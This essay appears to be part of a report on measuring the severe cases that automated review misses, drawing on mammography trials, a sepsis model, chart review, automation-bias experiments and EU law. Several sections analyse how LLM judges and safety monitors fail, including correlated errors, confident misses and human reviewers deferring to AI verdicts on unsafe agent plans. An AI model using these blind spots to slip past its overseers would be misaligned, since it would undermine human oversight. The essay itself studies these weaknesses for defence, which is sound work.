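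| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
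| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The table includes every subtype except luminal A, which has the best outlook. Gommers and colleagues only describe the counts of invasive, large and aggressive cancers and do not claim that the differences are due to more than chance.

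MASAI tested AI together with radiologists, not AI alone. At least one radiologist read every image and made the final decision. Radiologists often overruled the software, calling back only 39% of the women it had placed in the riskiest 1%. In the 0.7% of cases where the software failed to produce a score, the images went through the standard reading, which is a much safer default than treating a missing score as a pass.

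Part of the benefit may come from the prevalence effect. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, analysed the first 80,000 women in the trial. Radiologists found one cancer for every 164 women in the AI group, but one for every 14 women with an AI score of 10. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to overlook fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely. The trial can't separate this effect from the help the AI's marks gave.

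The same reasoning is less reassuring for low scores. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000, but only one radiologist read each examination, knowing that almost none would show cancer.

Despite the overall gain, the software may be weaker at detecting one type of cancer. Radiologists found more cancers of most types in the AI group, but only 31 invasive lobular cancers, compared with 40 in the control group. These cancers can look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to turn up between screenings. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that the software gives lobular cancers low scores. If the software did have trouble detecting them, a programme that tracked only the total number of cancers found would miss the problem.

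### Did the AI group miss fewer cancers?

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists in the AI group found at screening. The group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because participants were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the 76 would therefore probably have been found at a later screening, or never.

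Finding a cancer one screening round earlier can be valuable, but some of the additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of those might never have done any harm. This concern is smaller because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type.

Sensitivity counts all of these as detected cancers. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the rise would have appeared without a drop in interval cancers.

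The trial's main outcome was interval cancers. Lång and colleagues set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account how much reading the AI would save. They therefore had to show that the true ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was probably below 1.2.

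The ratio was 0.88, and its confidence interval follows closely from the number of interval cancers in each group, $a$ and $b$:

$$0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}} = 0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} \approx 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

The interval's upper limit is just below 1.2, so the trial passed. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

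The trial had to be large because its precision depended on the number of interval cancers, and fewer than two women in 1,000 had one. With 10,000 women in each group, each group would have had about 17 interval cancers. Even if the two groups had the same number, the researchers could not have ruled out that AI nearly doubled it.

If the groups had tied, 100,000 women would have been too few for the trial to succeed. With 93 interval cancers in each group, the upper limit would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have needed roughly 260,000 women to succeed. Lång and colleagues had calculated that 100,000 would give at least an 80% chance of success, presumably because they expected AI to do better than standard reading.

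A 20% margin also allows a larger rise in misses than it seems to, because most interval cancers are not the reader's fault. If 31% of the control group's interval cancers had been visible at screening, as in the Swiss study, about 29 were real misses. The upper limit of 1.18 allows for about 17 more interval cancers in the AI group, and if all of those had been visible, misses would have risen by nearly 60%. The best estimate is that the AI group had fewer interval cancers, and its counts of large and aggressive tumours were also lower. The trial is good evidence that this way of using AI is safe, but it doesn't establish that fewer cancers were missed.

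The study is also limited because it used one Swedish reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one AI product, and most of the radiologists were experienced. The radiologists knew which group each image belonged to, though the women did not know which group they were in.

### Images that no radiologist reads

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, an early feasibility study, tested whether software could clear the images that looked safest. It used 2,652 examinations that radiologists had already read for other research. If radiologists had skipped the examinations that the software scored 5 or less, they would have had 47% fewer to read, but 7% of the cancers would have gone unread. With a cut-off of 2, they would have had 17% fewer to read, and 1% of the cancers would have gone unread.

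Results from the first 80,000 women in MASAI suggest a better trade-off. About 76% of the examinations in the AI group scored 1 to 7, and these contained six of the 244 cancers that radiologists found, or 2.5%. The single radiologist who read these examinations may have missed other cancers, which the 2.5% would not include.

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. The software tagged the least suspicious images as normal. If a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5%, the viewer showed a warning that prompted a second look. Those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

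The groups were hard to compare because the radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some used the AI viewer for images tagged as normal and their usual program for the rest, which concentrated suspicious images in the control group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After the researchers corrected for the choice of viewer, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6%. They checked the correction in many ways, but much of the reported benefit depends on it. They also had no data yet on interval cancers, so PRAIM doesn't measure how many cancers the radiologists missed.

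Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. Radiologists in the AI group had found 20 cancers among 154,891 of these images. Without those 20, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 57% less reading.

But the radiologists who found those 20 cancers could see the tag, and it may have made them less careful. They typically spent 16 seconds on an image tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag. In the control group, the software gave the same tag to 107,164 images, but radiologists couldn't see it. They found 25 cancers among those images, almost twice the rate in the AI group. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The numbers of cancers are small, and the radiologists' choice of images may explain some of the difference.

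A newer Spanish trial, AITIC, avoids the problem of choice by applying both methods to every woman. Under its AI method, no radiologist reads the low-risk images, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, 31,301 women took part, and each examination also had a standard double reading. ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the software used in both AITIC and MASAI. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI method left two-thirds of the examinations unread and found 15% more cancers.

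People also read the images that the software would have cleared, so the researchers can count the cancers people found in them. Cancers that both methods missed will appear only later, so the researchers need data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, to determine how many the software misses. The AI method also called back nearly 15% more women. Radiologists who called back 15% more women would find some additional cancers without software, though perhaps not as many.

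Better software may not be much better at detecting the hardest cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI model on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Testing only on cancers that radiologists had already found would not have revealed this lack of improvement.

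### A sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Hospitals have also adopted software without this kind of evidence. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model to warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly if untreated. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They identified sepsis from patients' records, whether or not the model had raised an alert, so they could count the cases it missed. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, a recall of 33%.

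It also flagged many patients, covering 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight of them to find one case. Doctors already knew about many of these cases. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged, 7% of everyone with sepsis, had not already received timely antibiotics.

Epic had reported that its model had a 0.76 to 0.83 chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without. In Michigan the chance was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A hospital couldn't work out from Epic's figures how many of its own sepsis patients the model would miss at the threshold the hospital planned to use.

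In 2022 Epic reworked the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before relying on it. Later research from Michigan suggests one reason the original could look better than it was. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's ranking score was 0.87 when they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay. The score fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

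The model may therefore have been picking up signs that doctors were already worried. Such a reviewer scores well on cases people have noticed but adds almost nothing on those they have missed. The same could happen to a content classifier whose inputs include the number of user reports.

These tests provide little evidence about the version Epic sells now or about other companies' sepsis software. Sepsis is also hundreds of times more common than the one-in-10,000 harms discussed earlier, so missed cases were far easier to count.

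### Harm that nobody reports

Even in hospitals, many failures don't come to light unless somebody looks for them. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, looked for adverse events, meaning injuries that result from medical care, in 795 admissions to three American hospitals. They compared three ways of finding them in the same admissions:

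| Method | Adverse events found |
|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 |
| Patient Safety Indicators, software that searches billing codes | 35 |
| Global Trigger Tool, a structured review of patients' charts | 354 |

With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers search a patient's chart for clues that something went wrong, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. When they find one, they read more closely to see whether the patient was harmed, and a physician confirms their judgement.

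The software missed around 90% of the events that a careful reader could find by reviewing charts. It relied on billing codes, which exist so that hospitals can get paid, and many injuries never receive one. The software still found about nine times as many events as staff reported, so a hospital that compared only those two methods would have thought it worked well.

Chart reviewers also miss cases, so 354 is probably too low. The tool also counts temporary injuries, and the comparison doesn't show whether the software was better or worse at finding the few injuries that killed or disabled someone.

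Language models can read the notes themselves, so they are a natural candidate for this work. Ghafouri's judges caught most of the errors planted in simulated hospital records, but in a real chart an injury may be visible only as a fall in blood pressure on one page and a transfusion on another. Classen and colleagues' design would suit a test of such models. A model and trained reviewers could separately review the same admissions, and physicians could then check everything that either flagged and read a random sample of the other charts. Almost any model would look good if compared only with voluntary reports.

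### What carries over to other kinds of review

A large technology company could easily match the size of MASAI. Suppose it randomly assigned conversations to two review systems that each missed 20 severe cases per million, like the reviewer in the earlier example. It would need about 4.7 million conversations in each group to get as many misses as MASAI's control group had, and a popular chatbot handles that many very quickly.

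The company would have much more trouble finding out which conversations ended badly. Sweden can link each woman's screening result to a cancer registry, and most women with a growing tumour are diagnosed before long. No registry tracks harm to people who followed a chatbot's dangerous advice. The company could use complaints, lawsuits and news reports, but if only one miss in ten surfaced this way, it would need ten times as many conversations for the same precision. It would also have to assume that misses were equally likely to surface in both groups. Public threats are more likely to surface than private ones, so a system that missed mostly public threats could look worse than one that missed mostly private threats, even if it missed fewer overall.

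Financial fraud is closer to the medical case, because a customer who loses money usually notices and tells the bank. An attack may also expose a serious software flaw, though that can take decades. Lawyers can't expect to learn about missed documents this way, because a relevant document that neither side finds may stay in the archive.

Medical screening also has fairly stable categories. A pathologist can examine tissue and determine whether it is cancer, and the answer would have been much the same five years ago. By contrast, psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies about suicide couldn't agree on which were dangerous, so waiting for more evidence would not have given them a firm count of missed cases.

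Because of this stability, the Swedish MASAI trial could enrol its first patient in 2021, report interval cancers in 2026, and still produce useful results, even though the company had released a newer version of the software. A company that replaces its language model every few months would, after a study that long, have results only for a model it no longer used. Lång and colleagues prepared for software changes by storing the trial's mammograms, so that researchers can run new software on them and compare its results with each woman's outcome. Other organisations could do the same with any item whose outcome they eventually learn, as long as privacy rules let them keep it.

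Finally, people who send threats, launder money or try to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot can change their methods to avoid detection, which tumours can't do, and they can keep trying until something gets through. A miss rate from two years of follow-up would reflect the methods they used during that time. If they have since found a kind of message that the reviewer always passes, the true miss rate could be far higher, and the company would find out only after more people had been harmed.

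## How should review be divided between machines and people?

In triage, people review only what the software flags, so they never see what it missed. Having people read everything would fix that, but few organisations can afford it. Between these two options, the best use of a person's time depends on how much damage a miss would do and whether the person would catch what the software missed. Experiments suggest that people notice less once they have seen that software marked something "clear", so a human check after an automated one can be much less useful than it seems.

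### When a check is worth its cost

A person should check an item when the harm the check is likely to prevent exceeds what the check costs:

$$p \times L \times h > c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the item is severe, $L$ is the loss if it gets through, $h$ is the share of severe cases a person would recognise, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

In the million-item example, the unflagged pool holds 989,921 items, of which 20 are severe. Suppose that checking an item costs $2, that people recognise 90% of severe cases, and that each miss does $100,000 of damage. Checking the whole pool would then cost about $1.98 million and catch 18 severe items, preventing $1.8 million of damage, so it isn't quite worth doing. If each miss does $200,000 of damage, the same work prevents $3.6 million of damage and is clearly worth doing. The break-even point is about $110,000 of damage per miss.

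The decision is much easier for flagged items. One in 126 is severe, so at the lower loss a $2 check prevents about $714 of damage on average.

Treating the unflagged pool as a single block can waste money. Suppose again that 15 of the 20 misses are among the 20,000 unflagged items with the highest scores. Reading those items costs $40,000 and saves $1.35 million even at the lower loss per miss. Reading the other 969,921 costs $1.94 million and saves only $900,000 even at the higher loss of $200,000 per miss. At that higher loss, a team that compared costs and savings only for the whole pool would read all of it, though three-quarters of the benefit would come from 2% of the items.

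Whether reading everything pays for itself depends on how common severe cases are ($p$) and how much damage each miss does ($L$), and organisations rarely know either. If a random sample of 1,000 items contains no severe cases, the pool could still contain anywhere from none to about 2,960. Reading everything would pay for itself at only about $740 of damage per miss if there were 2,960, but never if there were none. The damage per miss is just as uncertain, because the same bad advice about a drug may do nothing to one person and kill another. A company may also count only its lawsuits and lost customers, leaving out the losses that victims bear.

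A recall of 90% is generous, since radiologists missed 30% of the cancer cases inserted into their ordinary work. At 70% recall, the break-even loss rises to about $141,000. But the rule leaves out what a team learns from a check. One miss can reveal a whole kind of failure, and fixing that failure may prevent many more misses.

Some people will object that certain harms should not have a price. A company that enters $100,000 for a suicide treats a death as a business expense, and the people at risk never agreed to the figure. The company also chooses $L$, so it can justify less review by picking a lower number.

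Even if it never names a price, a company that knows its pool contains about 20 severe cases and leaves it unread has decided that preventing one isn't worth $110,000. It could instead set a limit on missed cases, then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but they don't need to ask what review costs first.

### Four ways to share the work

The table compares four arrangements on the million items, with human recall still at 90%. In the third row, people read every item of certain kinds, such as conversations with children. These kinds are assumed to include 20,000 unflagged items and eight of the 20 misses.

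| Arrangement | Items people read | Severe cases found, of 100 | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see only flagged items | 10,079 | 72 | anything the software passed |
| People also see 10,000 random unflagged items | 20,079 | 72 | nearly everything the software passed |
| People see flagged items and all items of certain kinds | 30,079 | 79 | unflagged cases of every other kind |
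| Machine and person review everything, and either can flag | 1,000,000 | 90 to 98 | cases that both overlook |

The random sample of 10,000 unflagged items usually finds no severe cases, since it contains 0.2 on average, but it can reveal large failures. If the software began to miss 1,000 cases of some new kind, the sample would contain about ten of them. A small sample would also have exposed the failure of the food-ordering agent's release gate, which passed 23 defects in 100 conversations.

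Reading every item in certain categories works well when a fact such as the user's age or the size of a drug dose, rather than the reviewer's own judgement, determines the category. It works badly when sorting the items is prone to the same errors as reviewing them, as with Meta's questionnaires for product teams.

The last arrangement finds the most and costs about $2 million. It requires the person to decide without seeing the machine's result, and hospitals don't always work that way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three uses of AI in mammography: replacing one of two radiologists, sorting the images by risk, and advising a radiologist who is still deciding. Sorting can introduce the prevalence effect because cancer is more common in some lists than in others. Advising involves the most interaction between the radiologist and the AI, so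 the study recommends testing it properly with radiologists before hospitals adopt it.

### A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes

The last row of the table gives a range because the total depends on which cases the person misses. If the person finds 90% of the 20 cases the software misses, together they find 98. If all ten of the person's misses are among those 20, they find only 90. A second reviewer's overall recall therefore matters less than its recall on the cases the first one missed.

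If two reviewers miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the severe cases, and the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will miss four of the same cases, so the second reviewer will catch 16 of the first one's 20 misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, both will miss about 11 and the second will catch about nine of the first one's misses. With a correlation of 0.60, both will miss about 14 and the second will catch about six.

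*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on the same 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Three online workers answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The correlation between the errors of people and models was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between those of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but always choosing the better of their two answers would have been right on 78.0%.

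This suggests that a person adds more to a model than another model does, even when the person is no more accurate. But the correlations cover errors of every kind, not only missed harms. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that were hard for models, which left people more room to help.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts $n$ judges with an average correlation $\bar\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

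$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

By this formula, the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five small models, each with two styles of prompt, were worth about 3.5. The formula describes the statistical information in the votes, but it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. It found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared errors about equally within and across companies. In their tests, the errors of frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore be a better second reviewer than another strong one if a flag from either reviewer is enough, though it will probably raise more false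 alarms. Hossain and colleagues tested majority votes instead. On one of their two data sets, adding small models to a group of frontier models didn't beat the best three frontier models.

Pooling models can still find many more errors than the best model finds alone. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also used papers with planted errors. The best model caught 71.6%, and all the models together caught 83.3%. Models searching a long paper may look in different places, while judges assessing one short item have less opportunity to differ.

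Recall alone can overstate the benefit of pooling flags, because pooling can't lower recall but can add false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. When Ghafouri combined six judges of hospital records, recall minus the false alarm rate rose only from 0.81 to about 0.85, because the judges' errors largely overlapped. Adding a rule-based checker helped more. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which language-model judges also struggled to catch in medical notes, so adding more models of the same kind is unlikely to fix this weakness.

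Human reviewers differ from one another more than AI reviewers do, at least when they review scientific papers. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point in 20.9% of the pairs compared, against 3.4% for two human reviewers. AI–human pairs overlapped less than AI–AI pairs. Low overlap is useful only if the different criticisms are correct, and some of the difference may reflect taste.

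Some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes that hospitals audit the overlap between doctors' and models' errors, cites evidence that the breast lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. It adds that, as far as its researchers know, current reporting standards for medical AI don't require anyone to measure that overlap. Separate recall figures for doctors and models can't replace this measurement, because they don't show how many cases both miss.

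### People miss more after a machine says "clear"

A person who would have noticed something the machine missed may overlook it after seeing the machine's verdict. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who studied it in aviation and argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have.

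Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Five radiologists read the same 90 images, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no help in the first session. In the other three, they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had actually chosen the verdicts, deliberately marking four of the cancers "normal".

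| Session | Misses among those four cancers |
|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 2.7% |
| Verdict shown, and radiologists told it would stay in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| Verdict shown, and radiologists told it would be deleted | 26.7% |
| Verdict kept, with a box around the suspicious area on "abnormal" images | 20.7% |

These estimates come from a statistical model based on only 20 readings in each session, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but even the smallest increase was statistically significant. False verdicts of "abnormal" also raised the rate of false alarms on eight healthy images from 51% to between 80% and 86%. When the verdicts were right, the radiologists did better with them than without.

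Boxes reduced the misses, even though the images marked "normal" had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists needed less effort for the other images and so had more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Telling radiologists that the verdict would be deleted made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance. With either change, radiologists still performed far worse than they did working alone.

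In an older experiment that Bernstein and colleagues cite, Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two groups of readers, one with software and one without. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers who used it said cancer was present, compared with 46% of those without it.

Experience somewhat protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for the first ten, to build trust, then wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures aren't miss rates, because the errors include ratings that were too high as well as too low, and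 the study didn't test a real product.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the review of AI outputs. They showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. They shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from following its first choice. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong on its own, people's accuracy still fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another method, Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in the ones it was sure of. On questions that Gemini had got wrong, this lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%.

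Both methods helped when the model was right, so average accuracy hardly changed. But people working alone missed 10.3% of the unsafe detailed plans by AI agents, while those with help missed 18.8% under one method and 15.1% under the other. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the groups might explain some of the gap.

Automation bias reduces the value of a human check. If a person would miss 2.7% of severe cases alone but 33% after seeing the software's "clear" verdict, they would find about 13 of the software's 20 misses instead of 19. The break-even loss for reading the unflagged pool would then rise from about $102,000 to $148,000. The $h$ in the cost rule therefore has to be the person's recall on cases the software passed, measured with the verdict on the screen if the person will see it in practice.

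The obvious remedy is to hide the verdict until the person has decided. Shi and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. They also cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion. The MASAI trial initially hid the software's marks but not its risk score. An organisation could measure the problem in its own staff by mixing severe cases falsely marked "clear" into their work.

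### Sending people the uncertain cases

If people can't read everything, the machine could decide the cases where it has high confidence and send the rest to human reviewers. This is efficient when most of the machine's errors are among its low-confidence verdicts. For rare, severe harms, the dangerous errors are the high-confidence ones, because no person reviews those cases.

Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's, mostly by comparing their confidence. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and types of human help. Even the rule that scored best on the test in each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better. A rule that always chose correctly between the two would have gained more than ten points. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones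 only moderately well, with ranking scores of 0.73 and 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5.

A second automated reviewer can also miss the first one's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts, 84 in all, and looked at how three language-model judges had scored the same items. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were unrelated to Jev's.

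Some of these errors are debatable, since human raters had disagreed about most of the ones that several people had rated. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language-model judge often cut costs by more than half, but it raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight.

Teams should also check what a confidence score means. Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, but many gave a high number with a verdict of "safe", apparently to express confidence in that verdict. A system that treated those numbers as the probability that an action was unsafe would send human reviewers the cases the judge considered safest.

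Disagreement between reviewers could also trigger human review. In the system that Clegg and colleagues sketch, one language model plays an anaesthetist and writes a risk assessment, others play specialists and write their own, and a judge compares them. If the anaesthetist's assessment omits a critical risk that a specialist found, the judge must cap the overall score at 69 out of 100 and send the case to a person. The cap prevents good marks on minor points from hiding a dangerous omission.

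But if both versions leave out the patient's old course of bleomycin, they agree, and no person sees the case. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't measure how often their system catches errors. In the earlier example of two reviewers with a correlation of 0.60, the reviewers would disagree on about 13 of 100 severe cases and both miss about 14.

### When people see the flag and the harm still happens

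In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police. The following February, the teenager is believed to have killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, before killing herself.

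The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reported that OpenAI said it refers users to the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. By September 2026, British Columbia was suing the company in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

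A test of OpenAI's software would count this case as a success, because the software flagged it and people read it. The decision that mattered was whether to go beyond a ban and tell the police, which had its own threshold. If OpenAI lowered that threshold, it would also report more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it reviewed where no violence followed, so this case alone can't show that the threshold was wrong. But it does show that a company can measure its software's recall perfectly and still not know how much harm its review prevents.

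Failures after the flag can also be mundane, like the error message that met a TikTok moderator who tried to remove a livestream of self-harm. The share of severe cases in which review prevents harm is roughly

$$\text{machine recall} \times \text{human recall} \times \text{share of confirmed cases with effective action}$$

If software flags 80% of harms, human reviewers confirm 90% of those, and the company acts effectively in half the confirmed cases, review prevents 36 of 100 harms. Raising the share that software flags to 90% would prevent four or five more. Raising the share of confirmed cases with effective action from 50% to 75% would prevent 18 more. A company that tracks only the share of harms its software flags would miss this larger opportunity. It could detect failures to act by recording what happened after every confirmed flag and having a second person review decisions to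 do nothing.

### What the law requires of human oversight

European law requires human oversight in some settings but sets no minimum recall for it. Once the rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though none of the experiments above tested whether awareness helps.

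Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, which applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects people from false alarms but doesn't help when the system misses a match, because there is nothing to confirm. Article 15 requires providers to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and to state it, but it doesn't set that level or require a separate figure for severe cases. Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles don't cover most of the platform reviews discussed earlier.

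Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. Platforms may not decide those complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Someone who reported a threat can complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can correct some misses. They can't correct a miss when nobody reported the threat, because there is no decision to challenge.

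A platform could therefore comply with Article 20 and still miss most severe cases. A legal minimum for recall would be hard to enforce, because proving even 80% recall in the million-item example takes well over 100,000 labels. Regulators could more easily specify how many unflagged items people must read in an audit, whether those reviewers can see the automated decision, and what the company must publish about the results.
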